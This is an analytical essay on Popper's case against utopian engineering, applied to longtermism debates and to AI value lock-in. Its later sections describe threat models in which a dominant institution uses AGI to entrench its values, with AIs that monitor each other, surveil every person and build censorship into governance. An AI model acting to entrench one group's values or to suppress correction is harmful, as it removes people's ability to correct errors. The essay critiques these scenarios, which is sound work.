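# Popper's Critique of Utopian Engineering in Debates on Longtermism and AI Value Lock-in

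## What did Popper mean by utopian engineering, and why did he reject it?

Utopian engineering is Karl Popper's name for rebuilding a whole society according to a blueprint of its ideal final state. Popper, a philosopher of science, thought this was dangerous however good the ideal. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed piecemeal engineering instead, which meant changing one institution at a time to fight the most urgent evils and adjusting as results came in. He called both approaches "engineering" because both assume that people can deliberately design and alter their institutions, which he accepted.

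Popper wrote *The Open Society and its Enemies* in exile in New Zealand. He came from a Jewish family and took a lectureship in Christchurch in 1937, a year before Nazi Germany absorbed Austria, as Kierstead (2019) recounts in *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*. He finally decided to write the book in March 1938, on the day he heard of the invasion, and worked on it into 1943. He later called it and its companion, *The Poverty of Historicism*, his "war effort", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* takes from his autobiography, although he never mentions the war in *The Open Society*. In the book he criticises Plato, Hegel and Marx, whose prestige, he thought, still misled the people on whom the defence of free societies depended. He spends much of it attacking historicism, the belief that social science can predict the course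 of history from its laws or trends. In chapter 9 he makes a separate argument against utopian engineering, meant partly for readers who had already stopped believing in historical destiny and so felt free to design the future themselves.

Most of that chapter predates the book and comes from "Ideal and reality in society", a lecture Popper wrote in 1940. Long stretches of chapter 9 repeat the lecture almost word for word, and the main addition is a discussion of Plato. The blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduced the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites* as a caution to programmers who like to rewrite software from scratch. Popper returned to the subject in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, and said more about why disagreement over ideals turns violent.

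### The case for a blueprint

Popper begins by fairly presenting the argument for utopian engineering. According to this argument, an action is rational to the degree that the person pursues an aim consciously and consistently and chooses means to suit it. Many aims are only steps towards a further aim, and anyone who loses sight of the further aim cannot tell whether the steps lead there. In politics, then, a government should decide what the finished society should look like, at least in rough outline, before it does anything practical. Only with that blueprint can it compare means and draw up a plan. In the 1940 version, the idealist also taunts politicians without a blueprint for struggling along without knowing where they are struggling to.

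Popper called this reasoning "convincing and attractive", and thought this made it more dangerous. He explained its error most clearly in 1947. He accepted that we can judge whether an action is rational only in relation to some end, but denied that the end has to be the final state of a historical process. A government can aim to rid a country of an epidemic, for example, and judge its hospitals by that aim without any view about the ideal society. If our aims concern human happiness and misery at all, we also have to judge a policy by what it does to people soon, as well as by what it may contribute later.

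### Why Popper thought it would fail

Popper's most basic objection is that nobody knows enough to plan a whole society. Knowledge of facts comes from experience, and people have had very little experience of planning on that scale, so the sociology it would need was, he wrote, "simply non-existent". He considered the utopian reply that society should gain this experience through large-scale experiments, because a socialist factory or village would tell us little about a socialist country. Popper agreed about the village, but he thought it a prejudice that a realistic experiment must recast everything. A new tax or penal law is an experiment under real conditions, and the surrounding institutions stay in place while people find out how the new one fits among them. *The Poverty of Historicism* adds, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, that when a reform is too complex, the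 reformer can no longer disentangle causes and effects, which is a further reason for small steps.

Alexander (2024) points out a gap in Popper's argument about knowledge in *We can work it out*. Popper writes that we "cannot" possess the necessary knowledge, but the only reason he gives is that we have had too little practice, and planners could get more. Alexander fills the gap with the history of the Soviet Union, where planners did try on an enormous scale. Undertakers had to build the planned number of coffins even if fewer people died, and chandeliers grew dangerously heavy because planners measured success by the raw material used. This is good evidence for Popper's suspicion, but it does not prove that no planner could ever know enough. It comes mostly from one country, and Alexander attributes part of the failure to the political paranoia of that country's leaders.

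Popper's second objection is that utopian engineering concentrates power. Rebuilding a society disrupts many people's lives for a long time, and the plan would never be completed if anyone it harmed could stop it. It therefore needs strong central rule by a few, which Popper expected to end in dictatorship. He was willing to suppose that the dictator means well, but authoritarian rule still discourages criticism, and a ruler who hears no complaints can hardly find out whether his measures do what he intended. The utopian engineer is in a worse position than an ordinary benevolent despot, because he expects complaints from the start and accepts them as a necessary part of the plan (Popper quotes Lenin's remark that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs). When he suppresses unreasonable objections, he suppresses reasonable ones too. The society then loses error correction, the ability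 to notice that a decision was wrong and reverse it. This argument seems to me to apply to the kindest ruler as much as to the cruellest.

The time a utopian project takes is another problem. The project will probably outlive the people who began it, and if their successors drop the ideal, everything people suffered for it may have been in vain. The founders may also change their own minds, since ideas will be in upheaval during the rebuilding. Steps taken towards the old aim may then lead away from the new one, and changing course exposes everybody to the same risk again. Popper adds that when an ideal is very distant, it is hard to tell whether a given step went towards it or away from it. By 1947 he had concluded that a planner who sees the problem of changing aims has a reason to stop people from changing their minds, through propaganda, suppressing criticism and erasing the memory of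 rival ideals.

The planner could avoid these problems if there were one unchanging ideal, a rational method for identifying it once and for all, and another for finding the best means to it. Popper thought that even Plato did not believe in a rational method for identifying the ideal, and relied instead on a kind of intuition. Ultimate ends cannot be chosen scientifically. In Popper's example, a scientist cannot learn from physics whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. A quarrel between two planners with different ideal states therefore resembles a religious one. Since each plan must involve the whole of society and keep the same aim for many years, each planner must win the other over or crush him.

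The step from disagreement to force is open to doubt, because democracies settle many disputes about ends by voting. Popper would have to answer that a vote can be reversed at the next election, so voting works for an insurance law but not for a plan that takes several generations. He did say that argument about ends could help a great deal in reaching a decision, though it could not prove one right. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, doubts that Popper can rationally defend his own political ends if he strictly separates facts from decisions.

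Chapter 9, unlike the lecture, also explains why the idea appeals. Popper thought that Plato approached politics as an artist who wants a beautiful new world in place of a patched old one. In the *Republic*, the philosopher-rulers ask for a clean canvas and get it by sending every citizen over the age of ten out of the city. Popper replied that the planners, their standards of decency and their plans all belong to the society they propose to wipe out. He also argued that the new society would be full of mistakes at first, and its makers would have to correct them through small adjustments or clean the canvas again.

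Popper used Russia as an example of both methods. The "war communism" of the early Soviet years swept away existing institutions and ended in economic breakdown. Lenin's New Economic Policy then brought back money, markets and private property. Popper considered this policy a kind of piecemeal engineering, though nobody had formulated its principles.

### One institution at a time

Popper lists health insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform among the institutions a piecemeal engineer might plan. He does not work through the health insurance example, but his principles suggest how it would go. The reformer begins with an evil that people can report for themselves, in this case being unable to pay for treatment when they fall ill. The government drafts a scheme for that problem and leaves the schools and courts alone. It then compares the results with what it expected. Perhaps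 casual workers cannot afford the contributions, or the clinics are too far from the villages. The people affected complain, officials change the rates or open more clinics, and the next year's results show whether the change helped.

Mechanical engineers plan complicated machines as a whole, and sometimes the entire factory that makes them, so the utopian may object that a society can be planned the same way. Popper answers that engineers can do this because they have already made all kinds of mistakes. A new engine draws on a long series of small improvements to older ones, and the engineer usually builds a model and adjusts its parts many times before drawing the final plans. Few manufacturers would put an engine into production from a blueprint alone, even one drawn by the greatest expert. On this account, large-scale planning works only after piecemeal trials, and only within the range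 of what they taught. This allows for some large-scale planning, but it gives little support to the designer of an ideal society, who has no earlier models to consult.

Popper's piecemeal method depends on mistakes doing limited harm and being correctable. He states this condition almost in passing, writing that if a blueprint for a single institution goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult". Otherwise a mistake may do more harm than its lesson is worth, or people may learn the lesson and be unable to use it. Popper warns here of a political danger, that the repercussions of a failed reform could be grave enough to destroy the will to attempt others. He also feared that people who had made great sacrifices for a plan would cling to it, and that powerful interests would come to depend on its success. But he never shows that every change to a single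 institution meets the condition, and later critics have pointed to cases in which a small change does lasting harm.

Popper thought it was a bad criticism of ideals to call them unattainable, since people have achieved many things that others had dogmatically declared impossible, including institutions that keep the peace within a state. Writing during the Second World War, he thought that similar institutions could prevent war between states and that this was "not even a very difficult problem". The piecemeal politician may even have a blueprint of the ideal society in mind, as long as he doesn't make other political action wait for it.

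Popper still supported substantial reforms. In 1947 he recommended a minimum income for everybody, new hospitals and medical schools, and a campaign against illiteracy. He also accepted some sacrifice, saying in chapter 9 that a fairly concrete and realizable end may justify temporary measures that a more distant ideal never could.

### Suffering before happiness

The piecemeal engineer looks for society's worst evils rather than its greatest good. Popper holds that every generation, including the living one, has a claim on the others. This is mainly a claim not to be made unhappy where others can avoid it, rather than a claim to be made happy, because no institution can make a person happy.

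Popper's case against utopian engineering is partly practical. He argues that people can agree about poverty or disease far more easily than about an ideal form of life. Those who suffer can judge their own suffering, and others can hardly deny that they would not like to change places with them, whereas we know ideal goods only from our dreams and those of poets and prophets. Where people agree, they can act through compromise and democratic vote.

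The other part is moral. In a note to the book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper writes that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. He adds that one man's pleasure cannot outweigh another man's pain. The encyclopedia treats this as negative utilitarianism, the view that policy should aim first at reducing suffering. Someone who rejects this view because they think happiness matters just as much as misery can still accept the practical argument that governments are better at recognizing misery.

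In the 1947 address Popper applied the moral argument to people who do not yet exist, arguing that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He held that we may not treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones, however great the promised happiness or however many generations would enjoy it. He allowed that all generations have an equal right to consideration, but held that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.

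Three ideas that became prominent after Popper's death have given these arguments a new use. According to longtermism, making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people have today; according to strong longtermism, it matters more than any other. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and is impossible or very difficult to change. Lock-in need not kill anyone, and the people who cause it may believe they are securing the best values.

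## Does longtermism repeat the utopian mistake?

Popper held that no number of happy future generations could justify sacrificing a living one. Strong longtermists usually give future people the same weight as present people, and since there could be vastly more of them, effects on the far future count for more than effects on the present. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once did research alongside longtermists, argues that on this view a large enough future can outweigh almost any harm today. Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, argues that longtermists rely on forecasts nobody can make. Masrani takes this argument directly from Popper, while Torres reaches a similar position in a different way.

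### How a vast future outweighs the present

Torres made the case in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). The argument starts from an estimate by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", that 10²³ biological humans could exist if we colonised the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Torres asks the reader to choose between lifting 1 billion living people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 percent of those future people, which is 10 billion people. The second option helps ten times as many people, and Torres thinks a longtermist has to choose it.

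The example is cruder than the reasoning it is meant to criticise, because it assumes that the future people will exist. If the chance of colonising the supercluster were 5 percent, the expected number of people helped would be 500 million, fewer than relieving poverty would help. But Bostrom later estimated that 10⁵⁸ conscious beings could live in computer simulations, and with numbers that large, the expected number helped would be greater for the future even at minute probabilities.

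The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill do include probability in the figures Torres quotes. They suppose that there will be 10¹⁴ future lives and that somebody can lower the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. This saves an expected 1 million lives, so they value it as much as saving a million people. Torres imagines them choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes the 10¹⁴ future lives very slightly more likely, and says they would have to flip a coin. In an early draft, they wrote that we can often ignore an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, at least to begin with. They later dropped that suggestion, as Masrani notes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*.

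All these sums compare ways of helping people. Popper worried about planners who harm people for the sake of an ideal, so Torres needs a further step to show that longtermism could justify such harm. Torres takes it in *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to critics, using an example by Olle Häggström, a longtermist sympathiser, in which Bostrom's claims seem to give a reason for a nuclear attack on Germany. In a simple reconstruction of the arithmetic, an attack that removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, would save 100 million lives in expectation, more than the population of Germany. But a nuclear attack could easily raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, and then the same method would forbid it. Anyone who relied on the method alone would be deciding whether to kill tens of millions of people by guessing which of two tiny probabilities was larger.

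Torres thinks real believers might do something like this. In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, a magazine feature that also interviews a defender of longtermism, Torres compares longtermism with Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich and with the Taiping rebellion, a utopian religious movement whose war with China's rulers killed over 30 million people. Torres gives a similar warning about MacAskill's "utopian visions" in *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*. The comparisons are good evidence that people will kill for a promised paradise, but much weaker evidence about longtermism, since it has funders and research institutes and no army.

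The argument resembles Popper's, and in Farsight Torres even recommends "piecemeal change", though without mentioning Popper. But Popper thought an ideal became dangerous when it was distant and required rebuilding a whole society. For Torres the danger comes mainly from the size of the number, and someone could accept the arithmetic without having a blueprint for society.

### Quotations, limits and malaria nets

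In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out the opening words, which limit the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next line, which suggests that perhaps we should regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. These omissions matter for understanding what Bostrom believes. Torres replied that the target was the view Bostrom had articulated, whether or not he held it, and that longtermists are trying to influence very powerful people. This reply seems partly fair, since a reader can act on an argument and forget its qualifications.

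Balwit's more important reply is that longtermists accept moral limits on what they may do. Several of them have written about the dangers of always following expected value. They also stress moral uncertainty, which means not relying entirely on one ethical theory. Anyone who gives even moderate weight to human rights has a reason not to bomb Germany, whatever the expected value. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, adds that the Germany example is a familiar objection to every theory that judges actions only by their results, and that longtermists need not hold such a theory.

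Belfield also thinks Torres's tiny probabilities are unrealistic. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield believes that good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce the risk by 1 to 10 percent. With figures this large, the case for reducing the risk doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. This is only an illustration, because Ord's figure is a personal estimate and covers more than extinction. Still, Popper's rule against sacrificing the living would be no objection to work that reduces this risk.

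These replies show that a longtermist can consistently refuse to commit atrocities, but not that longtermism itself rules them out, because the limits come from other moral beliefs. Balwit partly relies on the character of longtermists, many of whom give to charity and avoid meat out of concern for suffering. This would not have reassured Popper, who was willing to suppose that the dictator in his argument also meant well.

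Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the same Oxford institute and the defender Farsight interviewed, said he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. He added that the search for justice had led to the Gulags, but that this is no reason to give up on justice. Torres offers as a counterexample the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in *Time* that states should be willing to strike data centres in countries that defy a ban on advanced AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. But this argument doesn't depend on future generations. Yudkowsky expects the AI to kill everyone, whereas on Torres's figures a nuclear war would kill perhaps 5 billion people and leave 3 billion alive. Like Popper's utopians, though, he is willing to risk enormous harm on the basis of a forecast.

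Popper also feared that planners would stop hearing criticism. Torres reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists. Longtermism grew up largely within effective altruism, the effort to do the most good with limited money and time. Torres argues that this movement, with $46.1 billion in committed funding, discourages critics through its funding choices. Balwit replies that critics are invited to speak at prominent forums and that longtermists often criticise one another. Both accounts rest mostly on personal experience, so it is hard to know how common the pressure is.

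Balwit denies that most longtermists are utopians. They agree much more about what to avoid, such as extinction or a permanent tyranny, than about what they want, and they hope to leave later generations free to choose. If so, most of Popper's objections to blueprints don't apply to them, because they have no plan that would require crushing their rivals. His moral objection still applies, since people can sacrifice the present for future generations without any idea how those generations will live.

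Some of what effective altruists do fits Popper's advice well. He told reformers to fight concrete evils by direct means, and effective altruists pay for mosquito nets against malaria. People with malaria know they are ill, and researchers can test whether the nets help. According to Balwit, members of Giving What We Can, a group within the movement, have given over $240 million to charities, mostly in lower-income countries.

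This is a defence of effective altruism, however, and longtermism can compete with malaria for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that each $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe could be worth a trillion lives if 10²⁴ people might follow. That requires each $100 to lower the risk by only one in a trillion. Mosquito nets could not save that many lives for the same money. Balwit answers that longtermists are deciding where the next donation should go, not proposing to redirect all of society's resources. They were spending roughly $200 million a year when she wrote, compared with the $5–9 billion that philanthropists gave to fight climate change. Spending on that scale does not sacrifice a generation, but Greaves and MacAskill's arithmetic alone gives no point at which the spending should stop.

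In the forum debate over Masrani's first essay, *A case against strong longtermism*, one longtermist conceded a more practical weakness, that work on hard-to-imagine futures may achieve nothing, or do harm, because the people doing it get so little feedback. Popper would have recognised the problem, since someone who reduces a small risk of extinction may never know whether it made any difference, whereas malaria workers find out within a few years whether they were wrong.

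### Can anyone forecast the growth of knowledge?

Masrani objects to the forecasts behind the arithmetic. The objection comes from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where Popper sums up his case against predicting history in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
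3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no science of history that forecasts as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism, which aims at forecasts of this kind, therefore collapses.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody could state next year's discovery in full, they would already have made it. He gave a more formal proof in *The Open Universe* and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. He allowed that social scientists can still predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and he said the proof rules out predictions about history only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

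Masrani argues that longtermists confuse laws with trends. A law of physics holds everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, but a trend can stop, as a child's growth does. Masrani finds the same mistake in six scenarios from Greaves and MacAskill's later draft, each of which multiplies a number of centuries by the number of lives per century. The smallest has 10¹⁴ lives, from 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, and the largest has 10⁴⁵ digital lives across the Milky Way. But the smallest scenario doesn't extrapolate growth. It estimates how many people would live if humanity lasted about as long as a typical mammal species and kept a steady population. The real difficulty is deciding how likely each scenario is, and there is hardly any evidence for judging the Milky Way scenario.

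Masrani also accuses longtermists of falling into what Popper called a trap, one he fell into himself as a young man when he briefly accepted the communist argument that socialism was bound to come, so everyone had a duty to help it arrive, whatever the sacrifice. Masrani thinks longtermists treat superintelligence and the settlement of space in the same way, and calls the long reflection, a proposed period for working out what future to aim for, their Utopia. The comparison is seriously flawed because longtermists, unlike Marxists, don't think their future is inevitable. They worry about existential risk because they think that future could easily fail to happen.

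Max Daniel, a colleague of Balwit's who debated Masrani online, asked why the conditional predictions that Popper allowed weren't enough for longtermists. Climate policy also depends on unpredictable knowledge, such as how good batteries will become, yet nobody concludes that we should ignore the climate. Daniel thought that forecasts about climate and about AI "differ in degree but not in kind". Masrani replied that climate forecasts rest on physical laws and AI forecasts only on trends. Forecasts of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes do rest on physical laws, but how much people will emit depends on politics and technology and can't be predicted from those laws. Masrani also doubts many climate forecasts that reach eighty or a hundred years ahead, which weakens his contrast with AI.

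Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction, where AGI means AI with roughly human-level general ability. AI has advanced a great deal since that exchange, and the dismissal now looks much too confident. But a trend that has continued for several years is not a law, and progress could slow down. Progress in AI also does not help anyone estimate the population of the galaxy in a million years.

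Daniel therefore seems right about the coming decades. We can have good reason to expect that someone will learn to build a dangerous technology even if we don't know how it will work, just as we can expect physicists to find a better theory without being able to write it down ourselves. Popper's argument is much stronger for the far future, but longtermists can partly avoid it. If humanity dies out, knowledge will stop growing, so we can predict what follows without guessing what anybody will discover. But we can't predict how many people would otherwise have lived, or how well, and the expected-value figures depend on both.

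Masrani also argued, separately from Popper's argument, that expected values over all possible futures have no definite meaning because there are infinitely many such futures. Daniel answered that by this reasoning nobody could estimate how many guests would come to a Christmas party the next day. The party could go in infinitely many ways, but the host only needs to estimate the number of guests.

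### Ranking futures without predicting them

In 2026 the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, used Popper against a different kind of longtermist theory, MacAskill's "saturationism". MacAskill had published a draft of it that April in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). Saturationism is a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes containing different numbers and kinds of lives. If we simply add up wellbeing, and one kind of life produces the most wellbeing for the resources it uses, the best future consists of endless copies of that life. MacAskill wanted to avoid this conclusion. He finds a varied future better, even if its average life is slightly worse.

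MacAskill asks the reader to picture all possible kinds of experience as a map. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area nearby. Every further experience of a similar kind adds less light, and each spot has a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones. Suppose that *n* equally good experiences of one kind are worth *n*/(*n* + 1). Ten of the same kind are worth about 0.91, while five each of two very different kinds are worth about 1.67. In MacAskill's own version, value levels off far more slowly, so a second copy of a wonderful life is worth almost as much as the first.

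The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that no theorist can draw the map in advance, because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about it. It calls the attempt historicism and quotes Popper's sentence about what we shall know only tomorrow, though it grants that there is nothing wrong with comparing possible futures in itself. MacAskill himself says that the map and its distances are, for now, "just mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want".

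That concession is hard to reconcile with the charge. A historicist in Popper's sense predicts the course of history, whereas MacAskill only says which of two futures would be better if it came about. The institute has stretched "historicist" to cover any theorist who tries to settle by calculation what people should work out for themselves. Popper did object to that, but he did so in his argument that no scientific method can determine our ultimate ends.

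The point about knowledge counts against any finished map, because nobody today can list every valuable experience that later people, or minds unlike ours, might discover. MacAskill could accept this and leave parts of the map blank. He presents the theory as a draft and doesn't ask anyone to believe it outright. But in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he adds that if the theory is roughly right, the best future is a very narrow target. Even a future full of varied and joyful human lives could miss most of the possible value if it left out forms of life unlike ours. A ranking becomes much more like one of Popper's blueprints when somebody uses it to steer a whole civilisation towards such a small target.

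## Does Popper's argument count against locking in values with AI?

Invasion, old age, rebellion and new technology have so far defeated rulers who wanted their values to last forever. Hitler's thousand-year Reich ended after twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI could remove all these obstacles. They mostly discuss what will become technically feasible, and say much less about whether anyone will use AGI to lock in their values.

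### How AI could make values permanent

An institution would first have to store its values. Writing does this badly because we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a technology they never saw. With AGI, the institution could store a whole mind that had discussed hard cases at length with the founders, and consult it later. It could also protect the stored data from decay by keeping several copies of every digit and going by the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of error, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would spread them around the world to keep a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, from destroying them all.

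Storing values perfectly doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep acting on them. An AI has to keep learning as the world changes, and its goals may shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart the original AI for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers, or reset its working systems often and have other systems monitor them. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep it from them, or even halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this part of their case than the rest, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

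The institution would also have to enforce its values. Human governments depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire, and on successors who may want something different from the leader who died. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not tire or need replacing, and there could be enough of them to watch every person individually. This assumes that somebody can build an AI that reliably has the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues expect this problem to be easier for a dominant institution, because human-level AI would be enough for its purposes and the institution could work slowly without a competitor overtaking it.

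Finally, it must have no rival able to overthrow it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens pursued different goals and voted to change its policies. A singleton therefore need not lock in any values, though it does remove the outside forces that might break a lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think such a dominant institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation or ran out of usable resources.

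In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age, but people keep altering it and it still goes wrong. This is a good argument against the view that immortality is enough, but it is weaker against a system of deliberate resets and checks, because no city has ever had one.

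Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, attacks a different premise, Finnveden and colleagues' supposition that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. On that premise, AGI would become dangerous in this way only after something close to world peace, which Schliesser finds utopian. This is a fair reason to think lock-in less likely, but Bostrom describes another route, in which one agency gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. Schliesser also notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in came through conquest, which suggests that agreement may not be necessary.

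### What happens to Popper's objections

Popper never considered a ruler of this kind, so we can only infer how his objections apply to it. His worry that the founders' successors would drop the ideal is clearly weaker here, because an AI could hold the blueprint constant. How much difference this would make depends on how much of the problem was due to succession. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

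Keeping the ideal constant solves only part of the planner's problem. Popper said the planner would also need a rational method for identifying the right ideal, and an AI that copies its founders' values perfectly will copy their mistakes too. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, a practice people had long accepted almost without question. If a government in 1700 had been able to lock in its values, it might still be enforcing slavery today.

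AI weakens part of Popper's argument about criticism and strengthens another part. Popper thought a dictator would hear few complaints. An AI that watched everybody might hear all of them, and it could correct many errors about means, such as a clinic in the wrong place. But complaints about the goals would achieve nothing. In the scheme that Finnveden and colleagues describe, an AI's doubts about the institution's original principles are a warning sign, and engineers would usually respond by modifying the AI's design. Popper feared that planners would use propaganda and censorship to stop people from changing their minds. Here, planners could build the censorship into the AIs that govern. Finnveden and colleagues are describing what is possible, and they hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy.

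A wrong blueprint would also be much harder to abandon. The Bolsheviks gave up war communism when the economy broke down, but a dominant AI institution could survive complete economic stagnation. Bostrom lists ways that other countries normally limit the damage a bad state does: they may overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can copy a more successful neighbour. None of this would work in a bad singleton. Bostrom is describing a loss of error correction, though he does not mention Popper.

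Popper's worry about rival planners also becomes more serious, because whichever planners lose may lose permanently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. That might prevent a war, but the compromise would still bind everyone born afterwards.

How strongly Popper's objections count against lock-in depends on what people lock in. Finnveden and colleagues' examples include reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and a guarantee that future decisions will be democratic. A weapons ban is not a blueprint for an ideal society, and a guarantee of democracy lets later generations change their minds about nearly everything else. Popper's objections seem to me very strong against locking in a religion and fairly weak against locking in the weapons ban.

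### Would a long reflection be a utopia?

If nobody yet knows which values deserve to last, one option is to wait. Toby Ord proposed a long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), in passages that Masrani quotes. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where its long-term potential is safe. It would then take its time working out which future is best, and only afterwards pursue it. Ord compares the first two steps to designing a constitution for humanity, and says the reflection's ultimate aim is "a final answer" about the best kind of future.

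Masrani calls the long reflection a Utopia and reads Ord's remark that "the rest can wait" as an instruction to drop everything else. That reading seems unfair, because Ord had just said that reflecting on the best future was not the most urgent task, so "the rest" most naturally means that reflection and what follows it. The long reflection is also a period for choosing a future, not the final society. Unlike Popper's utopian, Ord wants to deal with the dangers first and leave the ideal for later.

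But the words "a final answer" support Masrani's charge. If Popper was right that no scientific method can settle our ultimate ends, people might still favor different answers after centuries of discussion, and anyone who permanently put one into practice would have to override those who preferred another.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill defended the long reflection as a way to let reason, empathy and debate guide our values before anyone takes a drastic step that might lock them in. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether the reflection might be dangerous if our moral progress so far had been luck, since another thousand years could undo it. MacAskill answered that moral progress isn't generally a random walk, because good arguments do influence people, though he thought their influence was weak. His proposal is more modest than a search for a final answer, and much closer to Popper,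 who wanted people to be able to keep criticising their government's actions.

Somebody would still have to keep the world safe and stop impatient groups from acting early, perhaps for many centuries. Hanson objects that any power strong enough to do this could lock in its own values, and that MacAskill overlooks this danger in his book. MacAskill later described a very similar danger in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). Viatopia is his term for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He calls the danger "lock-in escape velocity", meaning that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one.

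Finnveden and colleagues explain how that could happen. A dominant government might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. Its leaders could become surer of their values along the way, without ever locking them in on a particular day. If all of humanity took part, this might look like a long reflection, but a small group in power could go through the same process.

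In *The Open Society*, Popper argued that political philosophy should ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. By that standard, people would have to be able to remove the guardians of a long reflection. It is hard to see how guardians who could be removed would also have enough power to restrain every faction on Earth for centuries.

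Deciding when to end the reflection is just as difficult. If the guardians announce that the answer has been found, they have in effect chosen the values themselves. If the public decides by vote, a later public may disagree, and it will have no say unless it can reverse the decision. Popper would presumably have preferred a reflection that never ended, but that would be an open society with better protection against catastrophe and would not produce Ord's final answer.

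### Fixing some things to keep the rest open

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill accepts that this sort of openness may need something permanent to protect it. He calls this the lock-in paradox: we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In the passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, he argues that if nobody interfered, the ideologies that brought the most military power and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. He wants to protect certain forms of free speech and encourage political experiments. He also raises the possibility of international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should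 push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

Popper's paradox of tolerance is similar. In a note to *The Open Society*, he argued that unlimited tolerance makes tolerance disappear, because the intolerant will destroy a society that does not defend itself. He concluded that tolerant people should claim a right to suppress the intolerant, by force if necessary, but he thought suppression would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion could keep intolerant movements in check. He was thinking of movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with violence.

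Popper and MacAskill both limit a freedom to preserve it, but MacAskill's version is riskier. Popper's government responds to a particular threat and can stop when the threat has passed. An institution that solves the lock-in paradox has to exist beforehand and remain in place, so a mistake in its design could last as long as the institution does. For example, a limit on national populations might penalise a peaceful country that grew only because many people wanted to move there.

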